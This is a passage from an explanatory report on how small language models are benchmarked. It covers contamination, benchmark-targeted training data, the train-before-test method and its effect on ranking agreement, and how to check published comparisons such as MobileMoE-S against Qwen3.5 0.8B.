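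| Unfiltered | 77.8 | 47.7 | 60.5 | 80.7 | 63.3 | 44.2 |
| DCLM-Baseline filter | 81.4 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 80.3 | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similar to the ten benchmarks | 82.9 | 53.3 | 63.1 | 83.2 | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similar to the 39 benchmarks | 81.9 | 51.3 | 58.3 | 79.4 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The model trained on text filtered to target the ten benchmarks averaged 3.2 points higher on them than the model trained on unfiltered text, and the same on the other 39. Judged only by the ten usual benchmarks, it would look like the best of the four models, but it tied for last on the other 39 and scored lower than the unfiltered model on those that test mathematics and logic.

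The result was milder with Nemotron-CC, where targeting the ten benchmarks raised the average score on the other 39 from 45.0% to 48.5%, while the DCLM-Baseline filter raised the same average to 50.4%. So targeted text can improve a model more widely, but by less than the scores on the targeted tests suggest.

The researchers also trained more than 500 models of different sizes to estimate how much compute the method saves. With the first collection, targeting the ten benchmarks reduced the compute needed to reach the same average score on them about 4.7-fold compared with unfiltered text. The saving was almost 18-fold for ARC-Easy, 14-fold for ARC-Challenge and 10-fold for PIQA, but only about threefold for HellaSwag and twofold for WinoGrande. An apparent gain in training efficiency can therefore depend heavily on which tests a developer averages.

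Contamination doesn't explain these gains. The researchers targeted only training questions and removed passages from the first collection that overlapped with the test sets. In a smaller trial, skipping this step raised the average by only 0.2 points. They didn't clean Nemotron-CC this way, because exact phrase matching can't detect rewritten test items. They also didn't check whether the gains last after a model has learned to follow instructions.

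### What developers disclose about contamination

Most developers don't publish enough information for outsiders to judge how much of a test was in the training data. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked the main model of each of 30 developers, using results released before September 2024. Only nine developers met their minimum standard. Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2 had open training data that anyone could search. The developers of GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Palmyra and Apple's models had published an analysis of the overlap or described how they removed test items. The 21 that didn't meet the standard included the developers of Falcon, Phi 3 and Stable LM 2. Zhang and colleagues didn't judge how good the published analyses were.

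HellaSwag is a recurring problem in the contamination analyses that exist. Meta's report *Llama 2* (2023) found that contamination appeared to have raised scores on only two tests, HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU, and more for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion one. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), an outside audit, classed 8.3% of HellaSwag items as contaminated, close to the 8.4% in Meta's analysis. By Meta's figures, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 7.4 points higher on the contaminated items than on the rest, which raises its total HellaSwag score by about 0.6 points. That effect is small, but it is twice LLaMA-13B's lead over GPT-3 on this test.

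The contamination figures for the next generation are far higher. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta estimated that 96% of BoolQ, 85% of HellaSwag and 55% of PIQA were contaminated. These percentages depend on how contamination is defined, so they don't show that contamination of HellaSwag increased tenfold. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) lists several definitions that developers have used. For GPT-3, OpenAI flagged an item if a single run of 8 to 13 tokens matched the training data, while for PaLM, Google required at least 70% of the item's short token sequences to match.

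Singh and colleagues compared such definitions by how much the flagged items seem to help a model. Their measure is:

estimated performance gain = accuracy on all items − accuracy on uncontaminated items

If a model scores 80% on a whole test and 74% on its uncontaminated items, the estimated gain from contamination is six points. The researchers concluded that contamination may have inflated scores more than developers had reported. But the measure shows only a correlation, because items taken from popular web pages may be easier for any model, even one that never saw those pages. When 85% of a test is contaminated, the remaining 15% may be unusual in other ways.

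The training data may also include the web pages that HellaSwag and BoolQ draw on, even if it doesn't include the benchmarks themselves. A model trained on the original article has an advantage on a HellaSwag item even if it never saw the wrong endings. Training on a BoolQ paragraph gives less of an advantage, because the test includes the paragraph in the prompt for every model.

Singh and colleagues found heavy overlap with HellaSwag and PIQA both in the training data of the first LLaMA models and in the Pile, the older collection used to train Pythia. Because older models' training data is contaminated too, contamination is a poor explanation for newer models' lead, though it can still distort any comparison between two models.

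In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested four open base models, all larger than the small models in this report. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after the answer. Some models went on to write out other test questions word for word. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85% of the OpenBookQA test, including the options and correct answers, while the other three reproduced none of it.

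The audit found much less for the usual small-model tests. None of the four models reproduced a complete HellaSwag or PIQA item. ERNIE reproduced 2.7% of ARC-Challenge, and no model reproduced more than a trace of ARC-Easy. The audit didn't include BoolQ. Qin and colleagues caution that finding no matches doesn't prove the training data was clean. Their test would also miss a model trained on HellaSwag's source articles, because a match required all four endings.

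Counting every reproduced item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6% and moved it from first place to last. This penalty is harsh, since the model might have answered many of those questions correctly without having seen them. On OpenBookQA, its adjusted score is 14%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The adjusted scores are a reason to doubt ERNIE's original scores, but they aren't useful estimates of its ability.

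### What a causal reading has to assume

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divide the newer models' lead into a part that comes from training on the test task and a part that comes from anything else about those models. They estimate the first part at 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K, and the second at about zero on both.

This holds only if the shared fine-tuning brings every model to the same level of practice, whatever it had before. More practice must therefore stop having an effect beyond some point. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides some independent support for such a limit. The pretraining mix for its models already included instruction data with many multiple-choice questions, and further training on that format produced only inconsistent changes on general benchmarks.

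The argument also assumes that fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing similar data into pretraining, which is what developers do. The lead recreated in older models suggests that the effects are at least similar in size. The calculation also treats most relationships between the variables as linear.

The choice of fine-tuning data matters too. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) objects that training the same base model on different reasoning datasets can give very different scores, and that the training questions supplied with MMLU mostly test reading comprehension rather than knowledge.

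Fine-tuning may also damage newer models more, which would hide a real advantage. Springer and colleagues found that long pretraining can make small models more fragile, and newer models generally train on more tokens. There is a hint of this in the 56-model study, where accuracy fell after fine-tuning for Qwen2 and four other newer models, including Llama 3 8B, until the researchers cut the learning rate. Their test with the best learning rate for each newer model makes this explanation unlikely for MMLU, but they did not run that test on other benchmarks.

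The estimates are also less precise for mathematics. The standard error of the part not due to test-task training is 0.9 points on MMLU but 3.2 on GSM8K. The GSM8K data show no evidence of a general improvement, but they are still compatible with one of about six points.

### Unfair advantage or real improvement?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude were better prepared. The organizers didn't ban altitude training, and it became a normal way to prepare. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that developers can't reliably be stopped from training for tests, so testers should give every model the same preparation, a method now known as train-before-test.

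*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) examines a more direct practice, deliberately training on a benchmark's own datasets, which it compares to bribing voters in an election. It calculates how many datasets a developer would have to train on to put a model in first place. On a leaderboard with 24 reasoning tasks and 4,507 models, the median model would need 13 tasks if the ranking used average scores, and 22 if it used the average share of rivals that a model beats on each task.

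Their calculation assumes that training for one task leaves the other scores unchanged, which isn't always true. When the Apple researchers selected text to suit ARC-Easy alone, a model's ARC-Challenge score rose from 39.0% to 49.8%, but its score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, fell from 71.2% to 63.2%. A developer might need fewer tasks than the calculation suggests if the tasks are closely related, or more if they conflict.

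Such training is a real improvement for someone who wants a model to answer exam-style questions from a plain prompt. But if a developer cites the same score as proof of a more efficient training recipe, the evidence for MMLU is mostly against that claim. After equal fine-tuning, the improvement since November 2023 in the best MMLU scores for a given amount of compute shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

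Even after this adjustment, newer small models have the advantage of size. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B and took a similar amount of compute to train, so it was no more accurate for its training compute. But it has about a ninth of the parameters, so it takes far less compute to run and fine-tune.

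## Does giving every model the same fine-tuning make the comparison fair?

If developers prepare their models for a test to different degrees, a tester can try to correct for this by giving every model the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this to find out why newer models lead. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) developed the idea into a general way of comparing models, called train-before-test, and tried it on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They contrast it with direct evaluation, the usual practice of testing each model as released, which measures what a model can do now. They use train-before-test to measure what they call model potential, which is how well a model does a task once it and its rivals have had the same training for that task.

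### The same training for 61 models

The models have 70 million to 14 billion parameters and come from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi families. Of the 61, 37 are base models and 24 have had instruction training. The benchmarks include BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag and both parts of ARC, and each has at least 1,000 training questions. For every combination of model and benchmark, the procedure is:

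1. Take up to 50,000 of the benchmark's training questions, plus up to 1,000 separate questions for validation.
2. Fine-tune the model with LoRA, at rank 8, for five passes through the training questions. Do this three times, with learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00002 and 0.00005.
3. Test the saved checkpoints on the validation questions and keep the best one.
4. Test that checkpoint on up to 10,000 test questions, without solved examples in the prompt.

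Choosing checkpoints on validation questions avoids the inflation that probably affected test scores in the Mastercard study by Huang and colleagues. If fine-tuning doesn't help a model, the model keeps its untuned score. Instruction-trained models go through the procedure with and without their chat format, and the version that scores better on the validation questions counts. The procedure produced 1,464 selected models, one for each combination, and took at least 4,392 training runs.

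### How much more do the rankings agree?

Each benchmark ranks the 61 models, and Kendall's tau measures how well two such rankings agree. An invented example with four models shows how fine-tuning can change it:

| Model | PIQA, as released | HellaSwag, as released | PIQA, fine-tuned | HellaSwag, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 62 | 84 | 86 |
| Q | 78 | 70 | 85 | 88 |
| R | 76 | 55 | 80 | 79 |
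| S | 70 | 58 | 78 | 80 |

Four models form six pairs. As released, P beats Q on PIQA but loses to it on HellaSwag, and R does the same against S. The other four pairs have the same order on both tests, so Kendall's tau is (4 − 2) ÷ 6, or 0.33. After fine-tuning, only R and S are still ordered differently on the two tests, and tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. If there are no ties, two benchmarks disagree on a share of pairs equal to (1 − tau) ÷ 2, which is a third before fine-tuning and a sixth afterwards.

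In the real study, the average tau rose from 0.52 under direct evaluation to 0.76 under train-before-test. On average, two benchmarks therefore ranked roughly 24% of model pairs in opposite orders before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards. Tau rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Both exceptions involve SIQA. Its tau with CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test, fell from 0.72 to 0.59.

The next table gives each benchmark's average agreement with the other 23. In NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, a model has to write the answer from memory.

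| Benchmark | Direct, zero-shot | Direct, five examples | Train-before-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| PIQA | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| HellaSwag | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| NQ-Open | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Average of all 24 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Putting five solved examples in the prompt achieves part of the effect of fine-tuning with far less compute. Zhang and colleagues regard it as a weaker form of the same preparation.

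The five usual tests for small models agreed fairly well even before fine-tuning. Tau averages 0.77 over their ten pairs under direct evaluation and 0.88 under train-before-test. Much of the disagreement behind the low overall figure comes from tests such as MNLI and QQP, whose labels a model can learn quickly through fine-tuning, as GPT-Neo did. Average agreement between tests of this kind and the question-answering tests rose from 0.37 to 0.76. Fine-tuning therefore improves agreement among the five usual tests less than the headline result suggests, though it still roughly halves the share of model pairs that two tests rank in opposite orders, from 12% to 6%.

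Zhang and colleagues class BoolQ, OpenBookQA, NQ-Open and both parts of ARC as question answering. Agreement within this group rose from 0.61 to 0.83 after fine-tuning. Without NQ-Open, which had been the outlier, it rose from 0.75 to 0.87. Qwen1.5-14B ranked about 50th on NQ-Open before fine-tuning, below a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters, and about 14th afterwards. Qwen1.5-14B is very unlikely to contain less knowledge than the GPT-2 model, so its low rank before fine-tuning probably reflects how it wrote its answers.

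Agreement within the common-sense group (HellaSwag, WinoGrande, SIQA and CommonsenseQA) rose less, from 0.68 to 0.76, mainly because of CommonsenseQA. After fine-tuning, the other three agree with one another at 0.81 to 0.92, but with CommonsenseQA at only 0.59 to 0.72. Common-sense rankings now match question-answering rankings (0.81) slightly better than one another. A test's category is therefore a poor guide to which other tests will rank models similarly.

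Random error in the test scores doesn't explain the overall improvement. When Zhang and colleagues counted two models as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant, agreement still rose from 0.58 to 0.77.

### Models of the same size

A developer comparing two small models usually picks rivals of about the same size, and there the method does much less. Zhang and colleagues repeated the calculation for groups of at least five models of similar size:

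| Parameters | Tau, direct | Tau, train-before-test | Pairs in conflict after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | 0.38 | 0.65 | 18% |
| 1 to 2 billion | 0.53 | 0.56 | 22% |
| 2 to 3 billion | 0.45 | 0.70 | 15% |
| 6 to 7 billion | 0.34 | 0.42 | 29% |
| 7 to 8 billion | 0.19 | 0.28 | 36% |
| 9 to 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.43 | 29% |

Agreement between benchmarks improved in every group after fine-tuning, though only slightly in the group with 1 to 2 billion parameters. In the group with 7 to 8 billion, two benchmarks still rank more than a third of the pairs of models in opposite orders, compared with the 50% expected from random ordering. Some groups are so small that the differences between them may not mean much.

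Agreement should be lower among models of the same size. A 12-billion-parameter model beats a 70-million-parameter one on almost any test, and a comparison across all sizes includes many pairs that are this easy to rank. When models are the same size, more of the difference between their scores comes from noise or from real strengths in particular subjects. If one 7-billion-parameter model beats another on a single benchmark after fine-tuning, that is therefore weak evidence that it will win on the next benchmark, and the average tau of 0.76 doesn't apply to that comparison.

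### What does it mean that one factor explains 86% of the variance?

The scores form a table with 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find out how well a single number per model could reproduce it. In simplified form, the calculation looks for the numbers that best fit this equation:

score of a model on a benchmark ≈ average score on the benchmark + weight of the benchmark × potential of the model

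Each benchmark has one weight, and each model has one potential that applies to all benchmarks. If the equation reproduced every score exactly, this single factor would explain 100% of the variance. It explained 70% under direct evaluation and 86% under train-before-test. A second factor, which allows models two separate kinds of strength, explained another 13% under direct evaluation and 7% under train-before-test.

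The result arises partly because the models differ so widely. If someone measured the height, weight and shoe size of people aged 2 to 40, one factor, growth, would explain most of the variance, but shoe size would still be a poor guide to weight among 30-year-olds. Among the language models with published figures, Llama 3 8B took about 5,700 times as much compute to train as Pythia-70M, and the main factor rises with training compute.

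Two model families show the effect of this range. The largest Pythia model used about 170 times as much training compute as the smallest, and agreement between benchmarks within the family rose from 0.25 to 0.88 after fine-tuning. Among the Yi models, training compute varied less than twofold and agreement rose only from 0.25 to 0.30, with a single factor explaining 67% of the variance.

In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, an informal account of the study, first author Zhang (2026) calls the nature of the factor an open question, because data quality, model design and training settings probably contribute to it along with compute. For now, "potential" means whatever makes a model do well on most of these tests after fine-tuning.

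### Why perplexity worked here and failed elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues also measured how well the untuned models predict text. They collected Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and summaries of scientific papers, all from 2025 and therefore too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. They left out the Gemma models because the test software splits long texts in a way that ruins Gemma's scores.

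For base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning at an average tau of 0.78, which means perplexity ordered about 89% of pairs correctly. When perplexity was measured on the Wikipedia text, tau was 0.85 for BoolQ, 0.91 for HellaSwag and 0.93 for PIQA. In Zeng and colleagues' study of 50 model variants, perplexity ordered only 33% of pairs correctly, or a tau of about −0.34.

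Both results can be correct. Zeng and colleagues' variants all had 1 billion parameters and came from the same starting model, so they lacked the large differences in size and compute that make perplexity informative. They differed in training objective, and training to fill in hidden text worsened perplexity but improved fine-tuned scores. The base models in the 61-model study all trained on next-token prediction, the task that ordinary perplexity measures.

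Among the 50 variants, perplexity became less accurate at picking the better of two as the gap between their fine-tuned scores widened, which fits this account. A merely noisy measure should have done better on wide gaps. The opposite pattern suggests that whatever made some variants much better after fine-tuning also made their perplexity worse, and the training objective did both.

The instruction-trained models among the 61 show the same pattern, with an agreement of only 0.51 between their perplexity and their fine-tuned rankings. Instruction training tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text, so it also weakens the agreement between the two measures.

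Perplexity is therefore a reasonable way to rank base models of very different sizes that were all trained on next-token prediction. Neither study shows that perplexity can be used to identify the better of two such models of equal size. Testing that would require calculating the correlation within a group of, say, ten 1-billion-parameter base models from different developers.

### Could the rankings agree and still be wrong?

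Benchmarks could agree on how models rank because they share the same flaw. Fine-tuning might teach every model to exploit accidental clues in the answer options, and larger models might simply learn these clues faster. The rankings would then all measure skill at finding clues.

Zhang and colleagues argue that their rankings reflect something in the models themselves, because perplexity measured before fine-tuning predicts the rankings. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone doesn't create the order. But the rankings could still depend partly on how readily each model picks up clues in the dataset, because a model that predicts text well may also learn a dataset's quirks quickly.

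NQ-Open provides better evidence. It has no answer options, so a model can't gain by recognizing clumsy wrong endings. After fine-tuning, its ranking of models agrees with HellaSwag's at 0.84 and with ARC-Challenge's at 0.79. Much of this agreement must therefore come from something other than tricks for spotting wrong options. Such tricks could still decide the order of two similar models on HellaSwag.

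The rankings also may not predict anything beyond short tests. In 22 of the 24 benchmarks, the model only has to score fixed answers. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a weak correlation between base models' accuracy on widely used knowledge benchmarks and their results, after instruction tuning, on HealthBench, an open-ended test of answers to health questions. The knowledge benchmark scores came from untuned models, so the result doesn't contradict the 61-model study. But it does show that a good ranking for multiple-choice questions may not hold for long written answers.

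The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues began with 37 and dropped seven that require written answers, because these took a lot of compute to run and were too hard for the smallest models. They dropped another five, including SWAG, because more than 20% of the models didn't improve on them with fine-tuning. Most of the models that didn't improve had fewer than 500 million parameters.

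Leaving out tests on which the method didn't work probably makes it look more reliable than it is. A tester who picks a new benchmark won't know in advance whether the method will work on it. Reporting the agreement with and without those five tests would have been more informative.

They also excluded Paws-EN, a test of whether two sentences mean the same, because its ranking of models under direct evaluation ran opposite to the rankings from 23 of the 24 chosen benchmarks. They blame an odd prompt in the test software. Excluding it raised the agreement for direct evaluation, so if anything it made the improvement look smaller.

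### Is one recipe fair to every model?

The same fine-tuning may not suit every model equally well. Research on overtraining suggests that a model pretrained on a very large amount of text may need gentler fine-tuning, so a fixed learning rate would put it at a disadvantage. Trying three learning rates reduces this problem, as does keeping a model's untuned score if fine-tuning doesn't help. But all three rates lie within a factor of five, and every model got the same LoRA rank. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that LoRA may not have fully adapted some models.

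The amount of fine-tuning can also change which model scores higher. In *No Second Run*, one model trailed another early in fine-tuning and led it later, so their order depended on when the tester stopped. Train-before-test reports a single point on each model's learning curve. It also trains models far more for HellaSwag than for ARC-Challenge, which has a much smaller training set.

A developer could object that the fine-tuning recipe doesn't suit its model, just as it could object to a prompt. The objection to the recipe is easier to check, because anyone can repeat the fine-tuning with other settings and see whether the models' ranking changes. For two small models, trying a second LoRA rank and a wider range of learning rates would take little compute compared with the original study.

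### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Some benchmarks have no training questions, or have ones that don't resemble the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* proposes a version of train-before-test that needs almost no labelled data. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. It has two stages:

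1. The model repeatedly answers one question whose correct answer is known, 32 times per round, and gets a reward for each correct attempt. This teaches it what kind of answer the benchmark expects.
2. The model answers the test questions themselves, again 32 times each. The program doesn't use the correct answers. It treats the model's most common answer to a question as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it.

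The second stage relies on the model giving the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, and it can fail badly if the first stage is skipped. On a medical benchmark with four possible diagnoses, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses. Nearly every attempt then matched the majority answer, but accuracy was 25%.

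With both stages, the method raised the correlation between model rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, from 0.58 to 0.91. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.76 from the 61-model study because that study used a different measure, Kendall's tau.

Training on the test questions could give a model an unfair advantage, even without the answers. To check whether the models had only adapted to those questions, the researchers trained on half of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and tested on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves, so what the models learned carried over to new questions of the same kind.

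The medical benchmark shows how much a direct score can understate a small model's ability. Gemma 3 1B chose the right diagnosis in 21.9% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing, and in 42.3% after the two stages. MedGemma 4B, a medical model, went from 69.4% to 86%. The first stage used only four labelled cases, one for each diagnosis, which is too few to teach the models much medicine, so they must have already had most of the knowledge they needed.

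The paper also applies the method to models that other groups had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. Under direct evaluation, variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 27 points higher on average than the base model. After every model had gone through both stages, the gap had almost disappeared. One pair of Llama models with 3 billion parameters shows the pattern on MATH500:

| Model | Direct evaluation | After both stages |
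|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning on mathematics | 0.6% | 40.5% |
| After it (Oat-Zero-3B) | 50.0% | 46.3% |

The paper concludes that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. That may be right, and a score of 0.6% surely reflects the format of the answers more than mathematical ability. But the direct scores come from the papers that introduced the models, while the later scores come from the researchers' own tests. Different prompts or limits on answer length could explain part of the change, including the drop of almost four points for Oat-Zero-3B.

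The equalizing step is also a problem for this conclusion because it is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics. The experiment shows that a base model can catch up with little training, but not whether it does so by learning the format or by gaining some of the same skill that its rivals had gained earlier. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had trained on the worked solutions of a much stronger model, kept its lead, which suggests that real differences can remain after this step.

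The paper also reports that ordinary fine-tuning is sensitive to the choice of training data. When one 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets in turn, its MATH500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points. With the new method, changing the one labelled question altered the score by less than a point. This comparison favours the new method, since swapping a whole dataset is a bigger change than swapping one question. The comparison also matters less for BoolQ, PIQA, HellaSwag and ARC, which come with training questions. The new method suits tasks with short final answers, because a majority vote can't reliably identify correct code.

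### Would developers stop training for the test?

Train-before-test could also change what developers do before they release a model. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, treat a public ranking as a game. The organizer decides how much fine-tuning every model will get, and each developer then decides how much extra training for the benchmark to pay for. A developer has no reason to pay if, for every place r in the ranking,

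cost of overtaking the model in place r − 1 ≥ reward for place r − 1 − reward for place r

If this condition fails anywhere, some developer can gain by training a little more for the test, its rival can gain by responding, and the game has no stable outcome. Equal fine-tuning raises the left side because a model that has already trained a lot for the test gains less from extra training.

They illustrate this with five Qwen2.5 models on WinoGrande. Without shared fine-tuning, one model needed only 18 extra training steps (144 examples) to overtake another. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, overtaking would take at least 384,668 more steps, or about 76 passes through WinoGrande's training questions.

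The larger number comes from extending fitted curves to 128 times the longest run measured, so it shows only that overtaking would take a very large amount of training. The theory also assumes that the better model always scores higher after equal fine-tuning. This is plausible for five sizes of one model family, but a tester comparing similar models from different developers wants to find out whether it holds. A developer could also train for the test in ways that further fine-tuning doesn't cancel, such as choosing pretraining text on the same subjects.

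### Cost and use

Train-before-test takes much longer than direct evaluation. For Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, the reinforcement learning paper reports 19 minutes for direct evaluation, about two hours for its own method and more than ten hours for ordinary fine-tuning. The fine-tuning took that long because the researchers used two large collections of mathematics problems. A LoRA run on ARC-Challenge's small training set would take far less time. Zhang and colleagues argue that testers could save money by running fewer benchmarks, since the rankings agree. That works for models of very different sizes, but the rankings agree poorly within size groups, so comparing closely matched models still requires several benchmarks.

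The method also requires access to the model's weights or a provider that allows fine-tuning. Open models meet this requirement, but the method also needs training questions, which many newer benchmarks don't include.

LM-Harmony, a public ranking based on train-before-test, is for people who plan to fine-tune a model on their own data. Someone who uses a small model unchanged needs its untuned score in the format they intend to use, even if the fine-tuned score is a perfect measure of the model's potential.

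## How should a published comparison of two small models be checked?

A reader can check many of these problems in a published table without running anything. A useful table to practice on comes from Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileMoE*, which introduces three small Meta models for phones. They are mixture-of-experts models, in which most layers contain many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. The smallest, MobileMoE-S, has 1.3 billion parameters but uses only 272 million for any one token. Among its rivals is Qwen3.5 0.8B, which uses all of its 749 million. The paper gives these scores for the base versions:

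| Test | Solved examples | MobileMoE-S | Qwen3.5 0.8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0 | 58.9 | 54.9 | +4.0 |
| PIQA | 0 | 75.4 | 71.3 | +4.1 |
| SIQA | 0 | 46.8 | 42.1 | +4.7 |
| WinoGrande | 0 | 58.6 | 59.9 | −1.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 0 | 73.9 | 67.6 | +6.3 |
| OpenBookQA | 0 | 34.6 | 36.0 | −1.4 |
| BoolQ | 0 | 60.2 | 74.6 | −14.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 46.5 | 44.0 | +2.5 |
| MMLU | 5 | 43.7 | 48.2 | −4.5 |
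| Natural Questions | 5 | 12.6 | 6.2 | +6.4 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 5 | 33.2 | 19.5 | +13.7 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 3 | 39.0 | 39.6 | −0.6 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 3 | 31.8 | 40.9 | −9.1 |
| GSM8K | 8 | 36.2 | 44.1 | −7.9 |
| Average | | 46.5 | 46.4 | +0.2 |

The last gap is 0.2 because it is calculated from the unrounded averages. Chen and colleagues present results like this one as evidence that their models match larger ones while using two to four times fewer active parameters.

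### Who ran the tests, and how?

Chen and colleagues ran all the competing models themselves, using EleutherAI's evaluation harness with the same settings, instead of copying scores from other reports. Half of the tests included solved examples in the prompt, so the average isn't a zero-shot score.

Another team's paper, *HobbyLM* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026), provides a check on two of the rivals. It reports scores for SmolLM2-360M and Gemma 3 270M from the same harness, and gives the version (0.4.9.1) and the metric (acc_norm wherever the harness defines it). On the six zero-shot tests that both papers report, the scores differ by about half a point at most. On ARC-Challenge, SmolLM2-360M scored 38.5% without examples in one paper and 40.5% with 25 examples in the other.

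The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also covers these two models, but some of its scores are very different. It used ten solved examples for HellaSwag and none for ARC-Easy.

| Test and base model | MobileMoE paper | HobbyLM paper | MNN-Pocket report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, SmolLM2-360M | 56.5 | 56.4 | 43.0 |
| HellaSwag, Gemma 3 270M | 41.4 | 41.3 | 29.3 |
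| HellaSwag, Qwen3-0.6B | – | 53.8 | 41.0 |
| ARC-Easy, SmolLM2-360M | 68.1 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| ARC-Easy, Gemma 3 270M | 56.8 | 57.1 | 57.7 |
| ARC-Easy, Qwen3-0.6B | – | 58.1 | 65.6 |

Solved examples are unlikely to lower HellaSwag scores by 12 points. Raw log-likelihood scoring is a more likely cause, since it tends to lower HellaSwag scores and raise ARC-Easy ones. The difference also affects comparisons between models. On ARC-Easy, Qwen3-0.6B leads Gemma 3 270M by one point in the HobbyLM paper and by almost eight in the MNN-Pocket report.

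The formulation can matter even more. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) reports 80.8% on ARC for Qwen3.5 0.8B, while the MobileMoE paper reports 44.0% on ARC-Challenge. Including ARC-Easy would not explain the gap, because the model's score there is 67.6%, and any average of the two would still be below 80.8%. The models in the first paper probably answered by letter, since SmolLM2-360M and Gemma 3 1B score at chance in the same table.

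The number of test items and the software version also need checking. *Arkios* (2026), a report on an English-Nepali model, withdraws an earlier ARC-Challenge score of 43.4% because it came from only 500 of the 1,172 items and nobody had recorded the normalization. The full test gave 41.6%. The report still takes other models' scores from their own papers, including 57% for OLMo-1B on ARC-Easy. Arkios's 73.5% with ten examples is more than 16 points above that figure, but only about five points above the 68.3% that Gu and colleagues measured for OLMo-1B with five examples.

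### What does the rival's own developer report?

If a new comparison gives a rival model a much lower score than its developer reported, the new team may have tested it badly. *Small English language models*, on the website CodeSOTA, reproduces the scores on SmolLM2-135M's model card, which Hugging Face produced with a different program, LightEval. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a report on another model of that size, also re-tests SmolLM2-135M.

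| Test | Model card | HobbyLM re-run | L20-Edu re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, average of both parts | 43.9 | 44.0 | 44.1 |
| PIQA | 68.4 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| HellaSwag | 42.1 | 43.1 | 43.0 |
| WinoGrande | 51.3 | 52.3 | 52.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 34.6 | 33.2 | – |

The largest difference is 1.4 points, so the re-runs were fair to SmolLM2-135M. But the agreement is not close enough to confirm a one-point lead when one score is copied and the other is new.

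Developers don't always publish enough for this check. In a public *Request for Historical Evaluation Manifests for LFM2.5 Benchmark Reproduction*, outsiders asked Liquid AI for the settings behind its comparison of LFM2.5-2.6B with Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models. The requesters treat the published scores only as targets, record their own scores separately, and mark every undisclosed setting as unknown. This is better than assuming the harness's defaults and calling the result a replication.

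A developer's own pages can also give different scores for the same model. IBM's model card *Granite-4.1-30B-Base* gives the 30-billion-parameter model 67.7% on HumanEval, while IBM's blog post *Granite 4.1 LLMs* gives it 69.5%, a difference of three problems out of 164. The card also gives the 3-billion-parameter model 81.5% on MBPP, another set of short programming problems, and the 8-billion-parameter model 63.8%. Such a large lead for a smaller model over a larger one in the same family is a reason to check for a formatting problem before drawing conclusions about ability.

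### Are the models comparable, and what is missing?

MobileMoE-S is much smaller than Qwen3.5 0.8B if only the parameters used for each token are counted, and much larger if all of them are. It needs about a third of Qwen's computation per token, but a phone has to store all its weights, which take up roughly 0.6 gigabytes at four bits each, compared with 0.4 for Qwen. The claim that it "matches a larger model" is therefore true for computation but not for memory.

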